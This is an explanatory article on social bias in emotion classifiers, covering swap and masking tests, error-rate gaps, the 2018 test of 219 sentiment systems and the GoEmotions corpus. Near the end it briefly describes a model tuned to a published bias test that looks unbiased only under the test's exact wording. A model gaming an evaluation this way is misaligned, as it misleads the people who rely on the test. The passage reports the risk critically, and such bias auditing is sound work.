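# Social bias in emotion classifiers trained on online comments

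## What an emotion classifier does with a comment, and how social bias gets in

An emotion classifier is a program that assigns one or more emotions, or an intensity for each, to a piece of text. Given "Thanks, that made my day", it might return gratitude and joy. Sentiment analysis is the coarser task of scoring text as positive, negative or neutral. These scores measure valence, which is how positive or negative a feeling is. Developers usually build both from a labelled corpus, a collection of texts that people have labelled with the emotions they see in them. Many take the texts from Reddit, Twitter and similar sites, where comments are plentiful and often emotional.

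An emotion classifier can show social bias by rating a comment more negatively because it mentions women, Muslims or disabled people, or because its author writes in a minority dialect. Google apologised in 2017 after its sentiment tool gave negative scores to sentences such as "I'm a homosexual". Researchers have since measured gender discrimination in KOTE, a labelled corpus of Korean online comments.

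The harm a biased classification does depends on who acts on it. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists content moderation among the high-stakes uses. If a site holds angry comments for review and its classifier wrongly detects anger in comments that mention Muslims, the site will delay or remove harmless comments about Muslims, some of them written by Muslims. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) adds well-being monitoring, mental health and hiring. In well-being monitoring, failing to detect an emotion may do more harm than detecting one that isn't there, because nobody follows up on sadness the classifier missed.

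Opinion researchers can mistake a classifier's bias for a real difference in attitudes. Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues (2026), in *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)*, gathered 527 million Reddit posts about race, sexuality, age, disability, body weight and skin tone so that social scientists can track attitudes over 17 years. They ran three sentiment tools on the same sample of about 60,000 posts, and the tools labeled 20%, 35% and 64% of the posts negative. They warn that if a tool's training data ties a group to hostile language, an apparent difference between groups may come from the tool and not from what people wrote.

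### From a comment to a prediction

Suppose someone writes this on a city's Reddit forum: "Our new bus driver is a Muslim woman and she waited for me again today. Unbelievable." The writer is probably surprised and grateful, though a passenger sick of late departures could conceivably mean it sarcastically.

Researchers building a corpus download the comment along with thousands of others and give it to annotators, who label the texts. GoEmotions, a corpus of 58,000 English Reddit comments, is a good example of how this labelling works. Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) gave each comment to three annotators, and to two more if the first three did not agree on any label. The annotators, native English speakers from India, saw only the text, without the author or forum name. They marked whichever of 27 emotions they were reasonably confident the writer had expressed, or else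 "neutral".

Suppose one annotator marks the bus comment as surprise and gratitude, a second as surprise, and a third as annoyance. Before training their model, Demszky and colleagues dropped every label that only one annotator had chosen, so the comment would keep only surprise. They then split the corpus at random, with 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for a final test. Suppose the bus comment is in the test portion, so the model never trains on it.

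Demszky and colleagues started with BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of raw text, a step called pretraining. They added an output layer that produces one number, z, for each label, then fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a labelled corpus for one task. The sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns each number into a probability between 0 and 1. Every label has its own sigmoid, so the probabilities need not add up to 1 and a comment can be labelled with both surprise and gratitude. For each label, the training procedure computes a penalty, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is 1 if the merged annotation includes the emotion and 0 if it does not. It then adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty, which measures error only against the merged annotations.

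Given the bus comment, the finished model might return probabilities of 0.62 for surprise, 0.31 for gratitude and 0.08 for anger. A threshold turns these probabilities into labels. At 0.5, the comment is labelled only with surprise, and lowering the threshold to 0.3 adds gratitude. When Dorn and colleagues compared several popular classifiers, they counted an emotion as present if it scored 0.05 or higher, which would also label the bus comment with anger.

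Researchers then compare the predicted labels with the annotators' labels. Precision is the share of the model's predictions of an emotion that are correct. Recall is the share of texts with that emotion for which the model predicts it. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), and is high only when precision and recall are both high. If 20 of 100 comments are angry and the model predicts anger in 25, of which 15 are angry, precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75 and F1 is about 0.67. These tasks are hard, and the BERT model of Demszky and colleagues averaged an F1 of 0.46.

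An older method needs no training. A program can look up the words of a comment in a lexicon, which is a list that gives each word an emotional value, and average their values.

### People mentioned and people who write

The bus comment mentions a Muslim woman but doesn't show who wrote it. If the word "Muslim" raises the anger score, the bias concerns the people a comment mentions, and it affects anyone who mentions them. If the writer had instead put the same thought in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a rule-governed variety of English spoken in many African American communities, and the model had returned a high anger score because of the grammar or slang, the bias would concern the person writing, whatever the topic. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (2020) makes the same distinction for gender, with separate categories for the person spoken about, the person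 spoken to and the person speaking. Both biases can affect the same comment, as when a disabled woman writes about her own disability. They require different evidence because a researcher can change which group a comment mentions but not who wrote it.

A classifier that labels "Another Muslim driver. Send them all back" as angry shows neither kind of bias, because the comment really is hostile. Comments about a group can therefore be angrier on average without any fault in the classifier, so a raw difference in average scores is not enough to tell whether the classifier is biased.

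In the Reddit data of Hemmatian and colleagues, posts about Black people scored −0.21 and posts about White people −0.04, in standardised units averaged over the three sentiment tools. Posts about disabled, gay and fat people also scored lower than posts about their counterparts, while for age and skin tone the difference was reversed. The researchers had expected marginalised groups to attract more negative posts, and they treat the result as a sign that the labels are valid. They may be right, but tools that scored the word "Black" itself as negative would produce the same pattern for race.

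### Four places where bias can enter

The first source of bias is what commenters write. *Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg* (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a corpus in which "woman" often occurs with "nasty". To see how such a pattern can lead to a wrong prediction, suppose a training corpus has 1,000 comments that mention Muslims, 300 of them angry, and 1,000 that mention Christians, 100 of them angry. The odds of anger are 300 to 700 for "Muslim" and 100 to 900 for "Christian", a ratio of about 3.9. Suppose also that nothing else in the comments accounts for the difference. A simple model that adds up evidence word by word then gives the bus comment an anger score of 0.08 with "Muslim" in it and 0.02 with "Christian". A more ambiguous comment that would score 0.20 with "Christian" scores 0.49 with "Muslim". The model rates a harmless comment that mentions Muslims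 as more likely to be angry because other people's comments about Muslims were angry, even though every label in the corpus was correct.

BERT and similar models weigh words in context, so the effect need not follow this formula. It can even exceed the bias in the training data, which Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019) call overamplification in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*. In their example, 58% of the training image captions with a person in a kitchen mentioned women, and models trained on them predicted women 63% of the time. They also warn of selection bias, where the people who wrote the training texts differ from the people whose texts the model will later process. Reddit's users lean young and male, and the model has few examples to learn from when a dialect is rare in the corpus.

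Annotators have to infer a stranger's feelings from a few words. To measure how well they do this, Li and colleagues asked 123 social media users in the United States for 729 of their own posts and the emotions they had meant to express, then had other people label the same posts. Annotators who shared the author's age group, gender and race reached an F1 of 0.32 against the author's own labels, while those who differed in at least two of those traits reached 0.28. The difference is small but statistically significant. Both scores are low, though exact matches are hard to get with 28 labels to choose from. Five large language models given the same task averaged 0.40. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) includes a similar check on 1,001 short descriptions of events whose writers had named the emotion beforehand. Annotators erred more often on texts by men.

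Some corpora avoid the problem through the way they define their labels. Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) set out to capture "what emotion most people think the speaker might have felt" in *BRIGHTER*, a collection of emotion corpora in 28 languages. That is reasonable to study, but it means the majority's reading counts as correct even where the writer would object to it.

The pretrained model or the lexicon brings its own associations. Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* that text crawled from the web contains social biases, which language models can perpetuate or even amplify. Mohammad (2020), who has compiled several widely used lexicons, acknowledges in *Practical and Ethical Considerations* that lexicons may contain low valence scores for certain demographic groups. If two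 pleasant words in a comment score 0.8 and 0.7 and the name of a group scores 0.3, the average drops from 0.75 to 0.60, whatever the comment is about.

Researchers disagree about how much of a pretrained model's bias survives fine-tuning. The bias transfer hypothesis holds that stereotypes in the pretrained model carry over into the finished classifier. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) reports tests on two classification tasks, including sorting online biographies by occupation. In those tests, most of the variation in bias after fine-tuning came from the fine-tuning data, and reducing bias in the pretrained model changed little.

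Research on sentiment analysis, a task closer to emotion classification, suggests that both the labelled data and the pretrained model contribute to bias. Das, Guha and Semaan (2025), in *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, fine-tuned two pretrained models on each of 19 Bengali sentiment datasets. Of the 38 resulting classifiers, 61% gave significantly higher sentiment scores to male identities and 24% to female ones. Although both models were trained on the same datasets, the one built specifically for Bengali generally led to less bias than the multilingual one. Cleaning only the labelled corpus may therefore leave some of the bias in place.

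The last step is to choose the rules that turn annotators' ratings into labels and the model's probabilities into predictions. In BRIGHTER, annotators rate each emotion from 0 to 3, and Muhammad and colleagues count it as present if at least two annotators rate it above zero and the average exceeds 0.5. Ratings of 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 average 0.6, so the emotion counts as present. Ratings of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 average 0.4, so it counts as absent. If the two annotators who gave those 1s were the only ones who knew the writer's dialect, the final label leaves out the emotion they noticed.

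*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, goes further and calls majority voting a primary site of demographic discrimination that typically defaults to a Western, White and male perspective. Majority voting does discard minority readings, but whether it favors that perspective depends on whom a project hires. The GoEmotions annotators, for example, were all from India.

Researchers can also train on vote shares, so that the bus comment counts as two-thirds surprise, one-third gratitude and one-third annoyance. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, describe a trade-off from earlier work, in which merged yes-or-no labels can give better F1 after thresholding, while vote shares give probabilities closer to the spread of human judgments. They add that even vote shares do not preserve which annotator chose what. Someone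 would need that information to check whether one group of annotators was regularly outvoted.

The threshold can hide a bias or magnify it. If the anger score is 0.08 for the Muslim driver and 0.02 for the Christian one, a threshold of 0.05 labels only the first comment angry. A threshold of 0.5 labels neither angry, so the difference disappears from the labels although the model has not changed.

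### Swap test, masking test and error-rate gap

The swap test compares a model's output on two texts that differ only in an identity term, a word or name that refers to a social group or signals membership of one. The two versions of the bus comment are such a pair. Their anger scores differ by 0.06, and only the swapped word can have caused the difference. One pair proves little, so researchers average the difference over hundreds or thousands of pairs.

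The test works well for checking whether the identity term by itself changes the output, but it does not show which of the two outputs is right, or whether either is. The Bengali audit has this limit because Das and colleagues tested for differences between identities, not for correct sentiment. Swapping a name in a sentence also does not show how the model treats different writers. Most swap tests use templates, which are fixed sentences with a slot for the identity term. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* that templates give precise control but less variety than natural language. Poria and colleagues suspect that the usual templates are too simple, so a model could pass and still fail on ordinary comments. In real comments, though, a swap can change the meaning. For example, "He finally came out as gay" loses its usual sense if "straight"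 replaces "gay".

The masking test replaces the identity terms in real comments with a blank marker, then compares the model's scores for the remaining text about each group. Suppose 1,000 comments that mention women get an average anger score of 0.30, and 1,000 that mention men get 0.22. After masking, the averages are 0.25 and 0.22. Masking therefore removes 0.05 of the original 0.08 difference, and the remaining 0.03 comes from the rest of the text.

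That makes the test useful when comments are truly hostile, because it separates the effect of the group's name from the effect of the rest of the comment. It cannot show whether the remaining 0.03 reflects real anger or a biased response to other words, and "pregnant" or "hijab" may reveal the group even when its name is hidden. The blank also disturbs the comment. Poria and colleagues caution that masking words during training can leave gaps in meaning, and the same concern applies to masking them in a test.

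Neither of these tests shows whether the model's labels are correct. The error-rate gap is the difference between groups in how often the model's label is wrong, and it can be used both for people mentioned in texts and for people who write them. Researchers usually split the errors into false positives and false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of texts without an emotion in which the model reports that emotion, and the false negative rate is the share of texts with an emotion in which the model misses it. If a model reports anger in 20 of 200 calm posts by one group and in 50 of 200 calm posts by another, the false positive rates are 10% and 25%, a gap of 15 percentage points. These rates do not show which words led to the errors.

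They are also only as reliable as the labels. Suppose the annotators misread the second group's posts just as the model does, and mark 40 of those 50 calm posts as angry. By these labels, the group has 160 calm posts, of which the model gets 10 wrong, so its false positive rate is 6%. The model now appears to treat this group better than the first, when it actually treats it worse. For this reason, Dorn and colleagues let only African American annotators fluent in AAVE decide the labels of tweets with many AAVE features. Measured against those labels, SpanEmo, a popular classifier, had a false positive rate for anger of 60% on these tweets, compared with 25% on tweets with few or no AAVE features.

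## The 2018 test of 219 systems with sentences that differ in one name or noun

Before 2018, researchers looking for social bias in sentiment analysis mostly examined one or two systems at a time. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) ran the swap test on 219. They had access to so many because they helped organise SemEval-2018 Task 1, a competition in which teams built systems to predict the emotions in tweets. For each tweet, a system gave a score from 0 to 1 for either how strongly the writer felt anger, fear, joy or sadness, or for valence, where 1 was the most positive.

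### Sixty people in eleven sentences

Kiritchenko and Mohammad wrote their own test sentences, the Equity Evaluation Corpus, from 11 templates. Seven have one slot for a person and one for an emotion word, as in "[person] feels [emotion]" or "The conversation with [person] was [emotion]". The other four have no emotion word, as in "I saw [person] in the market".

Sixty phrases can fill the person slot. Forty are first names, with ten each common among African American women (Ebony, Latisha), African American men (Darnell, Jamel), European American women (Amanda, Katie) and European American men (Adam, Josh). The other 20 form ten matched pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "my daughter" and "my son". The emotion words come from Roget's Thesaurus. Each of the four emotions has five words for how a person feels ("annoyed", "furious") and five for situations ("vexing", "outrageous"). Each of the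 seven emotional templates combines the 60 phrases with 20 words of one type, which makes 1,200 sentences, and each of the four neutral templates makes 60. The total is 7 × 1,200 + 4 × 60 = 8,640 sentences.

Every person appears with every emotion word equally often, so the corpus does not link groups to emotions, as Zhang and colleagues point out. If a system detects more anger in the sentences about Latoya than in those about Katie, the difference comes from the system.

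The 50 competing teams received the corpus as a second test set "of unknown origin" and had to run the same final system on it as on the ordinary test tweets. They learned its purpose only after the competition, so they could not tune their systems for it. They submitted 219 sets of predictions: 46 each for anger, fear and sadness, 45 for joy and 36 for valence.

Like other swap tests, this one concerns bias about the people a text mentions, not about its writers.

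### 1,584 gender pairs and 144 race pairs

The gender test compared each female noun phrase with its male counterpart in the same sentence, which gives ten pairs. An eleventh comparison set the average score for the 20 female names against the average for the 20 male names. There are 20 × 7 + 4 = 144 combinations of template and emotion word, so each submission had 11 × 144 = 1,584 gender comparisons. The race test compared the average for the 20 African American names with the average for the 20 European American names once per combination, which gives 144 comparisons.

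Kiritchenko and Mohammad then ran paired t-tests on each submission to check whether the average difference was too far from zero to be due to chance. The statistic is t = d̄/(s/√n), where d̄ is the average difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences (how much they vary from pair to pair) and n is the number of pairs. Researchers often accept a result that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. But 219 submissions with two tests each make 438 tests, and about 22 of those would pass by chance even if no system were biased. They therefore divided 0.05 by 438, which gives a threshold of about 0.0001. With 1,584 pairs, t must be above roughly 3.9 or below roughly −3.9 to meet it.

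That is strict, but the test also assumes that the pairs are independent. They are not fully independent because they reuse the same few templates and emotion words, so some of the significant results may be less certain than they look.

### What the systems did with each emotion

The table gives the number of submissions that consistently scored one group higher.

| Task | Women higher | Men higher | No consistent gender difference | African American names higher | European American names higher | No consistent race difference |
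|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 21 | 13 | 12 | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 12 | 23 | 11 | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Joy | 25 | 8 | 12 | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Sadness | 18 | 16 | 12 | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Valence | 22 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 29 | 3 |

About 75% of the submissions on the four emotions, and 86% of those on valence, consistently gave one gender higher scores. More systems scored women higher for anger, joy and valence, while more scored men higher for fear, and sadness was nearly even. Kiritchenko and Mohammad connect this with the stereotypes that women are more emotional and that situations involving men are more frightening. They may be right, but almost any result would have fitted this explanation because it includes a stereotype for each direction.

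The race results were more uniform than the gender results. Most systems gave higher scores for anger, fear and sadness to sentences with African American names, and higher scores for joy and valence to sentences with European American names. Consistent differences were also more common for race.

They were small, however. In submissions with a significant difference, the average gap was at most 0.03, and for race it was closer to 0.01. If a site's anger scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a shift of 0.01 would push about one comment in a hundred across a fixed threshold. Single pairs could differ far more. The largest difference Kiritchenko and Mohammad report is 0.34, enough to move a sentence from 0.40 to 0.74 by changing one word. (They left out of their plots one last-placed system whose differences covered the whole range from −1 to 1.)

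In most groups of systems, average differences were larger on sentences without emotion words. Among valence systems that favoured women, for example, the average difference was 0.039 on these sentences and 0.023 on the full corpus. A sentence such as "My sister has two children" contains few other cues to emotion, so the word "sister" can have more effect on the score. Far fewer systems showed a significant difference on these sentences, but the test had much less power because it used only 44 gender comparisons.

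### Large differences in systems that passed

Some of the systems without a significant gender difference had the largest differences on single pairs. On the anger task, they scored the woman 0.042 higher on average in pairs where she scored higher, and the man 0.043 higher in the other pairs. For systems that consistently gave women higher scores, these averages were 0.019 and 0.014.

The t-test detects differences in a consistent direction, and large differences in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose one system scores women 0.005 higher on average, and its differences have a standard deviation of 0.02. Over 1,584 pairs, t is about 10, so the system counts as biased. If another system has an average difference of 0.002 and a standard deviation of 0.06, its t is about 1.3. It does not count as biased, although its score typically changes by about 0.05 when the gender changes.

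Many of the systems that passed were erratic, and most had done poorly on the ordinary tweets. Only one of the five most accurate systems for joy showed no significant gender difference, and the same was true for sadness. Passing this test is therefore a weak reason by itself to recommend a system.

The race comparison can hide even more, because it averages the scores for 20 names on each side before comparing them. A system that added 0.2 to Alonzo's anger score and took 0.2 from Jamel's would show no difference. This averaging is also one reason the differences within a system varied less across race pairs (a range of up to 0.15 on valence) than across gender pairs (up to 0.57).

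### Where the race pattern came from

Kiritchenko and Mohammad also tested their own baseline, a simple model that learned only from the words in the competition's training tweets. It gave European American names higher scores for anger, fear and sadness, and African American names higher scores for valence. Most submissions showed the opposite pattern on these four measures but matched the baseline on joy.

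Most teams had used other resources besides the tweets. Many relied on emotion lexicons and on embeddings, which represent words or sentences as lists of numbers learned from large amounts of text. If the tweets alone push scores one way and most finished systems lean the other way, that lean probably came from these outside resources. Kiritchenko and Mohammad more cautiously take the baseline result as a sign that the tweets contain some bias, which other resources and learning methods can strengthen, reverse or mask.

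The reversal alone is weak evidence. The baseline's differences on the race pairs varied by less than 0.002. The model only counts words, so a name missing from its training tweets cannot affect its scores, and names like Shaniqua and Torrance may hardly occur there. The small size of the effect is more informative than its direction, because it suggests that the model learned very little about these names from the tweets alone.

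The embeddings provide better support. The 40 names come from a 2017 study of word associations. Bryson (2017), who co-wrote the study, explains that it found African American names closer to unpleasant words in embeddings and European American names closer to pleasant ones. The corpus thus tested systems with names already known to carry this association. Robyn Speer showed that a classifier can easily pick it up. In ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, Speer uses a lexicon and ready-made embeddings, without any labelled tweets, to train a classifier to tell positive words from negative ones, then uses it to score whole sentences. Loukides (2018), in *What we learn from AI's biases*, reports that the classifier rated names associated with minorities as negative and gave "Let's go get Mexican food" a much lower score than the same sentence with "Italian".

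Later experiments make it harder to blame outside resources in general. In *Mapping the Multilingual Margins*, Câmara, Taneja and colleagues (2022) trained five models on the 2018 competition's emotion data and tested them on the original corpus. A word-based model showed no significant race difference, which fits the 2018 baseline. A model that averaged ready-made embeddings showed none either. The other three, which used pretrained language models, did show differences, but they predicted less fear and sadness for Black people, the opposite of the 2018 pattern.

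Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Beyond English*, found that leaving out pretraining can increase bias. They trained sentiment models on Amazon reviews in English, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, some from scratch and some from pretrained models. In every language the models trained from scratch were the most biased, though not always against women or minorities. For example, the German model trained from scratch often switched from "very positive" to "very negative" when a sentence mentioned a minority, while the pretrained one tended to make smaller changes.

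Outside resources remain the most likely explanation for the 2018 race pattern, since training on the tweets alone produced barely any difference and the names had known associations in word embeddings. Confirming this would require details of what each team used, which Kiritchenko and Mohammad left for future work.

### Would other sentences give the same answer?

Few people write "I made Alonzo feel irritated" on Reddit, and results on such sentences may not even carry over to other templates.

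Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, tested whether rewording the templates changes the result. They took the corpus's seven emotional templates and wrote 40 rewordings that kept the meaning, so that "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" became "[person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation". They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model similar to BERT, on the competition's valence data and ran the gender test separately for each template. For 13 of the 40 rewordings, the result differed from that of the original template. Nine changed from favouring men to no significant difference, three changed from no significant difference to favouring men, and one switched to favouring women.

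That is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a single template. The overall direction was more stable, with 28 of the 40 rewordings still giving men significantly more positive scores and only one favouring women. Some verdicts may also have changed because a slight shift moved a borderline result across the significance threshold. Pooling many templates, as Kiritchenko and Mohammad did, makes a result less dependent on any one wording, but 11 templates are still few.

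A test's templates can determine whether it finds bias. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) compares two sets of templates for testing whether BERT links traits such as empathy and resourcefulness to one gender. Only one set revealed significant differences.

*Towards Fairer NLP Models* (Sobhani and Delany, 2024) avoids templates by drawing test texts from the dataset a classifier was built for. The simpler of its two methods, identity term sampling, counts the male and female words in a text, such as "he", "aunt" or "waitress", assigns the text the gender with more of them, and drops ties. The other looks for grammatical patterns that contain such words, like "my mother" as the subject of a sentence. On six datasets where the gender was already known, identity term sampling was right for 89% to 99.9% of the texts it labelled, and the pattern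 method for 82% to 99.6%. Both worked poorly on texts that mostly use names.

Sobhani and Delany then used the pattern method to test a BERT sentiment classifier on real tweets with sentiment labels, which let them measure a gap in error rates instead of a change in score. The classifier recognised positive tweets equally well whether they mentioned women or men, but it recognised negative tweets 0.9 percentage points more often when they mentioned women.

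When the tweets were split by dialect, those in AAVE still showed almost no gap. In Standard American English, the classifier recognised positive tweets about women 2.1 points more often than those about men, and negative tweets about women 4.1 points less often. So it leaned towards classifying tweets about women as positive and tweets about men as negative, as most of the 2018 valence systems did. Sobhani and Delany's method identifies the gender of the person mentioned, who need not be the writer, although they describe the result as a difference between text written by men and by women.

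Testing on real tweets lacks the control of a swap test, because tweets about women and tweets about men differ in topic and tone, and some may be harder to classify. The method also cannot replace the corpus's race test, which depends on names. However, Sobhani and Delany's comparison with templates shows how much artificial sentences can differ from real data. Their hate speech classifier had an average accuracy across classes of 93% on one set of tweets but only 73% on template sentences.

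### What a name carries besides race

A first name can suggest a person's age or social class as well as their race and gender. Betsy and Roger, for example, may suggest someone older than Jasmine or Jamel. A system that reacts to the name could be reacting to any of these traits.

Names also differ in how language models split them. A common name may enter the model whole, while a less common one may be split into two or three pieces. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) studied this with 686 names and a BERT model that answers questions about social situations. Both names in the title also appear in the corpus. White and male names were more likely to stay whole. The model still treated Black and White names differently when they were split into the same number of pieces, but the number of pieces also had an effect when race and gender were held constant. A gap between two sets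 of names may therefore partly reflect how common the names are. Knowing this would help a developer find the cause, but people with rarer names would still get worse predictions.

One way around the problem is to mention the group directly. In their German test sentences, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compare "dem Türken" (the Turkish man) with "ihm" (him). Their Spanish version still uses names, chosen because people strongly associate them with migrants or non-migrants. *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (2023) uses both versions together with the English original.

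### More groups, and combinations of groups

The original corpus covers two genders and two racial groups. Kiritchenko and Mohammad planned to add others, and other researchers have since applied the idea to other kinds of bias, including disability bias in the BITS corpus. Câmara and colleagues made four new versions of about 8,000 to 8,600 sentences each. Two compare Latino with Anglo names, one in English and one in Spanish, and two compare Arab with Anglo names, one in English and one in Arabic. Fluent volunteers translated the templates.

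They also wanted to know whether a system treats Black women in a way that its treatment of Black people and its treatment of women would not predict. For this they fitted a regression to each model's scores:

Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + β₃X₁X₂

Y is the predicted intensity of an emotion, X₁ is 1 if the sentence mentions a Black person and 0 otherwise, and X₂ is 1 if it mentions a woman and 0 otherwise. The product X₁X₂ is 1 only for Black women, so β₃ measures any effect on Y beyond the sum of the separate effects of race and gender.

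Câmara and colleagues tested for the stereotype of the angry Black woman and report the opposite, because β₃ for anger was negative in all three models that used a pretrained language model. But a negative β₃ alone does not mean a lower score. In multilingual BERT, one of the three, the coefficients were 0.014 for race, 0.018 for gender and −0.015 for the combination. They add up to 0.017, so the model still predicted more anger for Black women than for White men. In English BERT the sum was −0.041, so that model predicted less anger for Black women. Câmara and colleagues acknowledge that the race and gender coefficients may absorb some of the bias against Black women.

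Their other results are just as mixed. Two of the English models predicted more fear for sentences about Arabs than for sentences about Anglos, while the main Arabic model predicted less. Both the English and the Arabic BERT models predicted more sadness for sentences about Arabs. A race or gender difference found in one model and language therefore doesn't reliably predict what another will show.

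### The corpus in 2025 and 2026

In their 2025 survey, Zhang and colleagues still value the corpus because it holds everything constant except the identity term. They list sensitivity to rewording, a binary treatment of gender and artificial sentences among its weaknesses, and note that African American people make up half of its racial mentions but 13.6% of the US workforce. They recommend treating it as a "bias stress test". That seems right, since equal numbers of mentions for each group make the comparison clean and are a problem only if someone reads the result as an estimate of how often bias occurs in real comments.

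Researchers have also adapted the test to language models that answer instructions. In *No LLM is Free From Bias*, Kumar, Urlana and colleagues (2025) gave all 8,640 sentences to four small and medium-sized models and asked them to rate emotional intensity from 1 to 100. They report the average difference between groups instead of the 2018 count of significant results. The average shows the size of a bias more directly, but large differences in opposite directions still cancel out.

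The test sentences are also now public, so a developer can train a model to pass them, whereas the 2018 teams did not know what the sentences were for. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) cites Seshadri and colleagues and warns that a model tuned to a published test might look unbiased only under that test's exact wording. The study asked two commercial models to rate places on qualities such as how intelligent or attractive the people there are, then repeated the questions in four reworded forms. Neither model was less biased specifically under the original wording. Rewording did change how often one of them, GPT-6 Luna, refused to answer. When the study gave it map coordinates and asked about intelligence, refusals rose from 10% with the original question to 61% with the scale reversed.

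## GoEmotions: how 58,000 Reddit comments were filtered and labelled

Researchers at Google, Stanford and Amazon released GoEmotions in 2020, and it has become a common starting point for emotion classifiers. Most earlier datasets used about six emotions, with joy as the only positive one. GoEmotions has labels for 12 positive, 11 negative and 4 ambiguous emotions, plus "neutral".

Many people download a model already trained on the corpus from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Users downloaded one of these, *roberta-base-go_emotions*, about 842,000 times in one month in mid-2026. That year Hemmatian and colleagues used a GoEmotions model to help label their Reddit posts about social groups, and *Modeling Emotional Dynamics in Agent-to-Agent Interactions on Moltbook* (2026) applied one to posts by AI agents. *Topic-Aware Multi-Task Mental Health Classification with Active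 Learning-Based Stepwise Relabeling* (2026) labelled posts about mental health with a GoEmotions model and used those labels to train a new classifier, so any bias in the first model can pass to the second. Researchers in Korea have also used a model trained on a translation of the corpus.

Reddit's users skew young and male and its language skews toxic, so Demszky and colleagues filtered the comments heavily to keep the corpus from reinforcing general or emotion-specific language biases.

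### Which comments got in

GoEmotions draws on an archive of Reddit comments from 2005 to January 2019. The researchers kept only subreddits, Reddit's topic forums, with at least 10,000 comments, and removed deleted and non-English comments. They also compiled lists of offensive or adult words, vulgar words, identity terms and religious terms.

Demszky and colleagues used the word lists for the first round of filtering. They removed subreddits that were not safe for work and had offensive or vulgar words in at least 10% of their comments. From the remaining subreddits, they removed every comment with an offensive or adult word. They kept comments that were only vulgar, because they consider swearing central to learning about negative emotions.

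The researchers then read the comments that mentioned identities and removed those they judged offensive towards an ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation or disability. This weakens the link between a group's name and anger in the training data, but it also leaves the model fewer examples of real hostility to learn from. They don't list religion among the grounds for removal, so a comment such as "Another Muslim driver. Send them all back" might have stayed in.

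A review of this kind can only catch comments that contain a listed term. Demszky and colleagues say that their lists may be incomplete, and a complete list would be very long. In *TIDE*, Klu and Sethi (2023) collected 15,123 identity terms for just three demographic categories. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) tests a bias-reduction method for misogyny detection that relies on a list of 24 terms that omits "women" and "woman", and concludes that dependence on such lists is a strong limitation.

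The remaining filters were meant to balance the corpus. Demszky and colleagues trained a pilot model on 2,200 labelled comments and used it to estimate the emotions in the rest. They excluded subreddits where more than 30% of comments were neutral, or where fewer than 20% were positive, negative or ambiguous. The average share of negative comments in a subreddit rose from 19% to 27%, while the positive share fell from 41% to 35%.

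GoEmotions then capped the number of comments for each predicted emotion at the median across emotions, and the number from each subreddit at the median across subreddits. If three subreddits had 50,000, 4,000 and 1,000 comments, the cap would leave 4,000, 4,000 and 1,000. The paper also limited comments to a total of 3 to 30 words and punctuation marks. This left 315,000 comments from 482 subreddits, from which it drew a random sample for annotation.

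The caps keep a few large, angry forums from dominating the corpus, but they don't balance the emotions in comments about any particular group. Suppose 3% of angry comments and 1% of joyful ones mention gay people. If the researchers discard half of the angry comments at random, about 3% of the rest will still mention gay people. Such mentions remain three times as common in angry comments as in joyful ones, and a model can learn that association.

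A model trained on a balanced corpus can still make unbalanced predictions. The GoEmotions model that Hemmatian and colleagues used classified 83% of their posts as neutral. They attribute this to the many neutral comments in its training data, but only 26% of the labels in GoEmotions are neutral, so that can be only part of the explanation.

### What the placeholders hide from the model

Demszky and colleagues replaced people's names and religious terms with placeholders. For training, the earlier bus comment would become "Our new bus driver is a RELIGION woman and she waited for me again today. Unbelievable." The word "woman" stays because they did not mask terms for gender, race, sexuality or disability.

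In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 comments about Muslims were angry, against 100 of 1,000 about Christians. With placeholders, the model gets 2,000 comments about RELIGION, 400 of them angry. It might learn to associate religion in general with anger, but it cannot learn from these words that Muslims attract more anger than Christians. However, the annotators saw the original words. If "Muslim" made some of them more likely to choose anger, that effect remains in the labels, now attached to religion in general.

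In use, the model processes comments containing words such as "Muslim" and "Christian", which appeared in its pretraining text but not in the labelled corpus. A pretrained model represents each word according to the contexts in which it appeared, and fine-tuning teaches the model which representations indicate anger, using words such as "hate". If pretraining placed "Muslim" closer than "Christian" to such words, the bus comment can get a higher anger score with "Muslim" than with "Christian". The placeholder may prevent a correction, because fine-tuning includes no calm, friendly comments that contain the word "Muslim".

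*Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious* (2021) examined the emotions that pretrained models link to social groups, including Muslims, Christians and Hindus. Models trained on a single language had mostly negative associations for most groups, while multilingual models were more balanced. Users could avoid the problem by inserting the same placeholders before running the classifier, but the example code for the popular Hugging Face model doesn't include this step.

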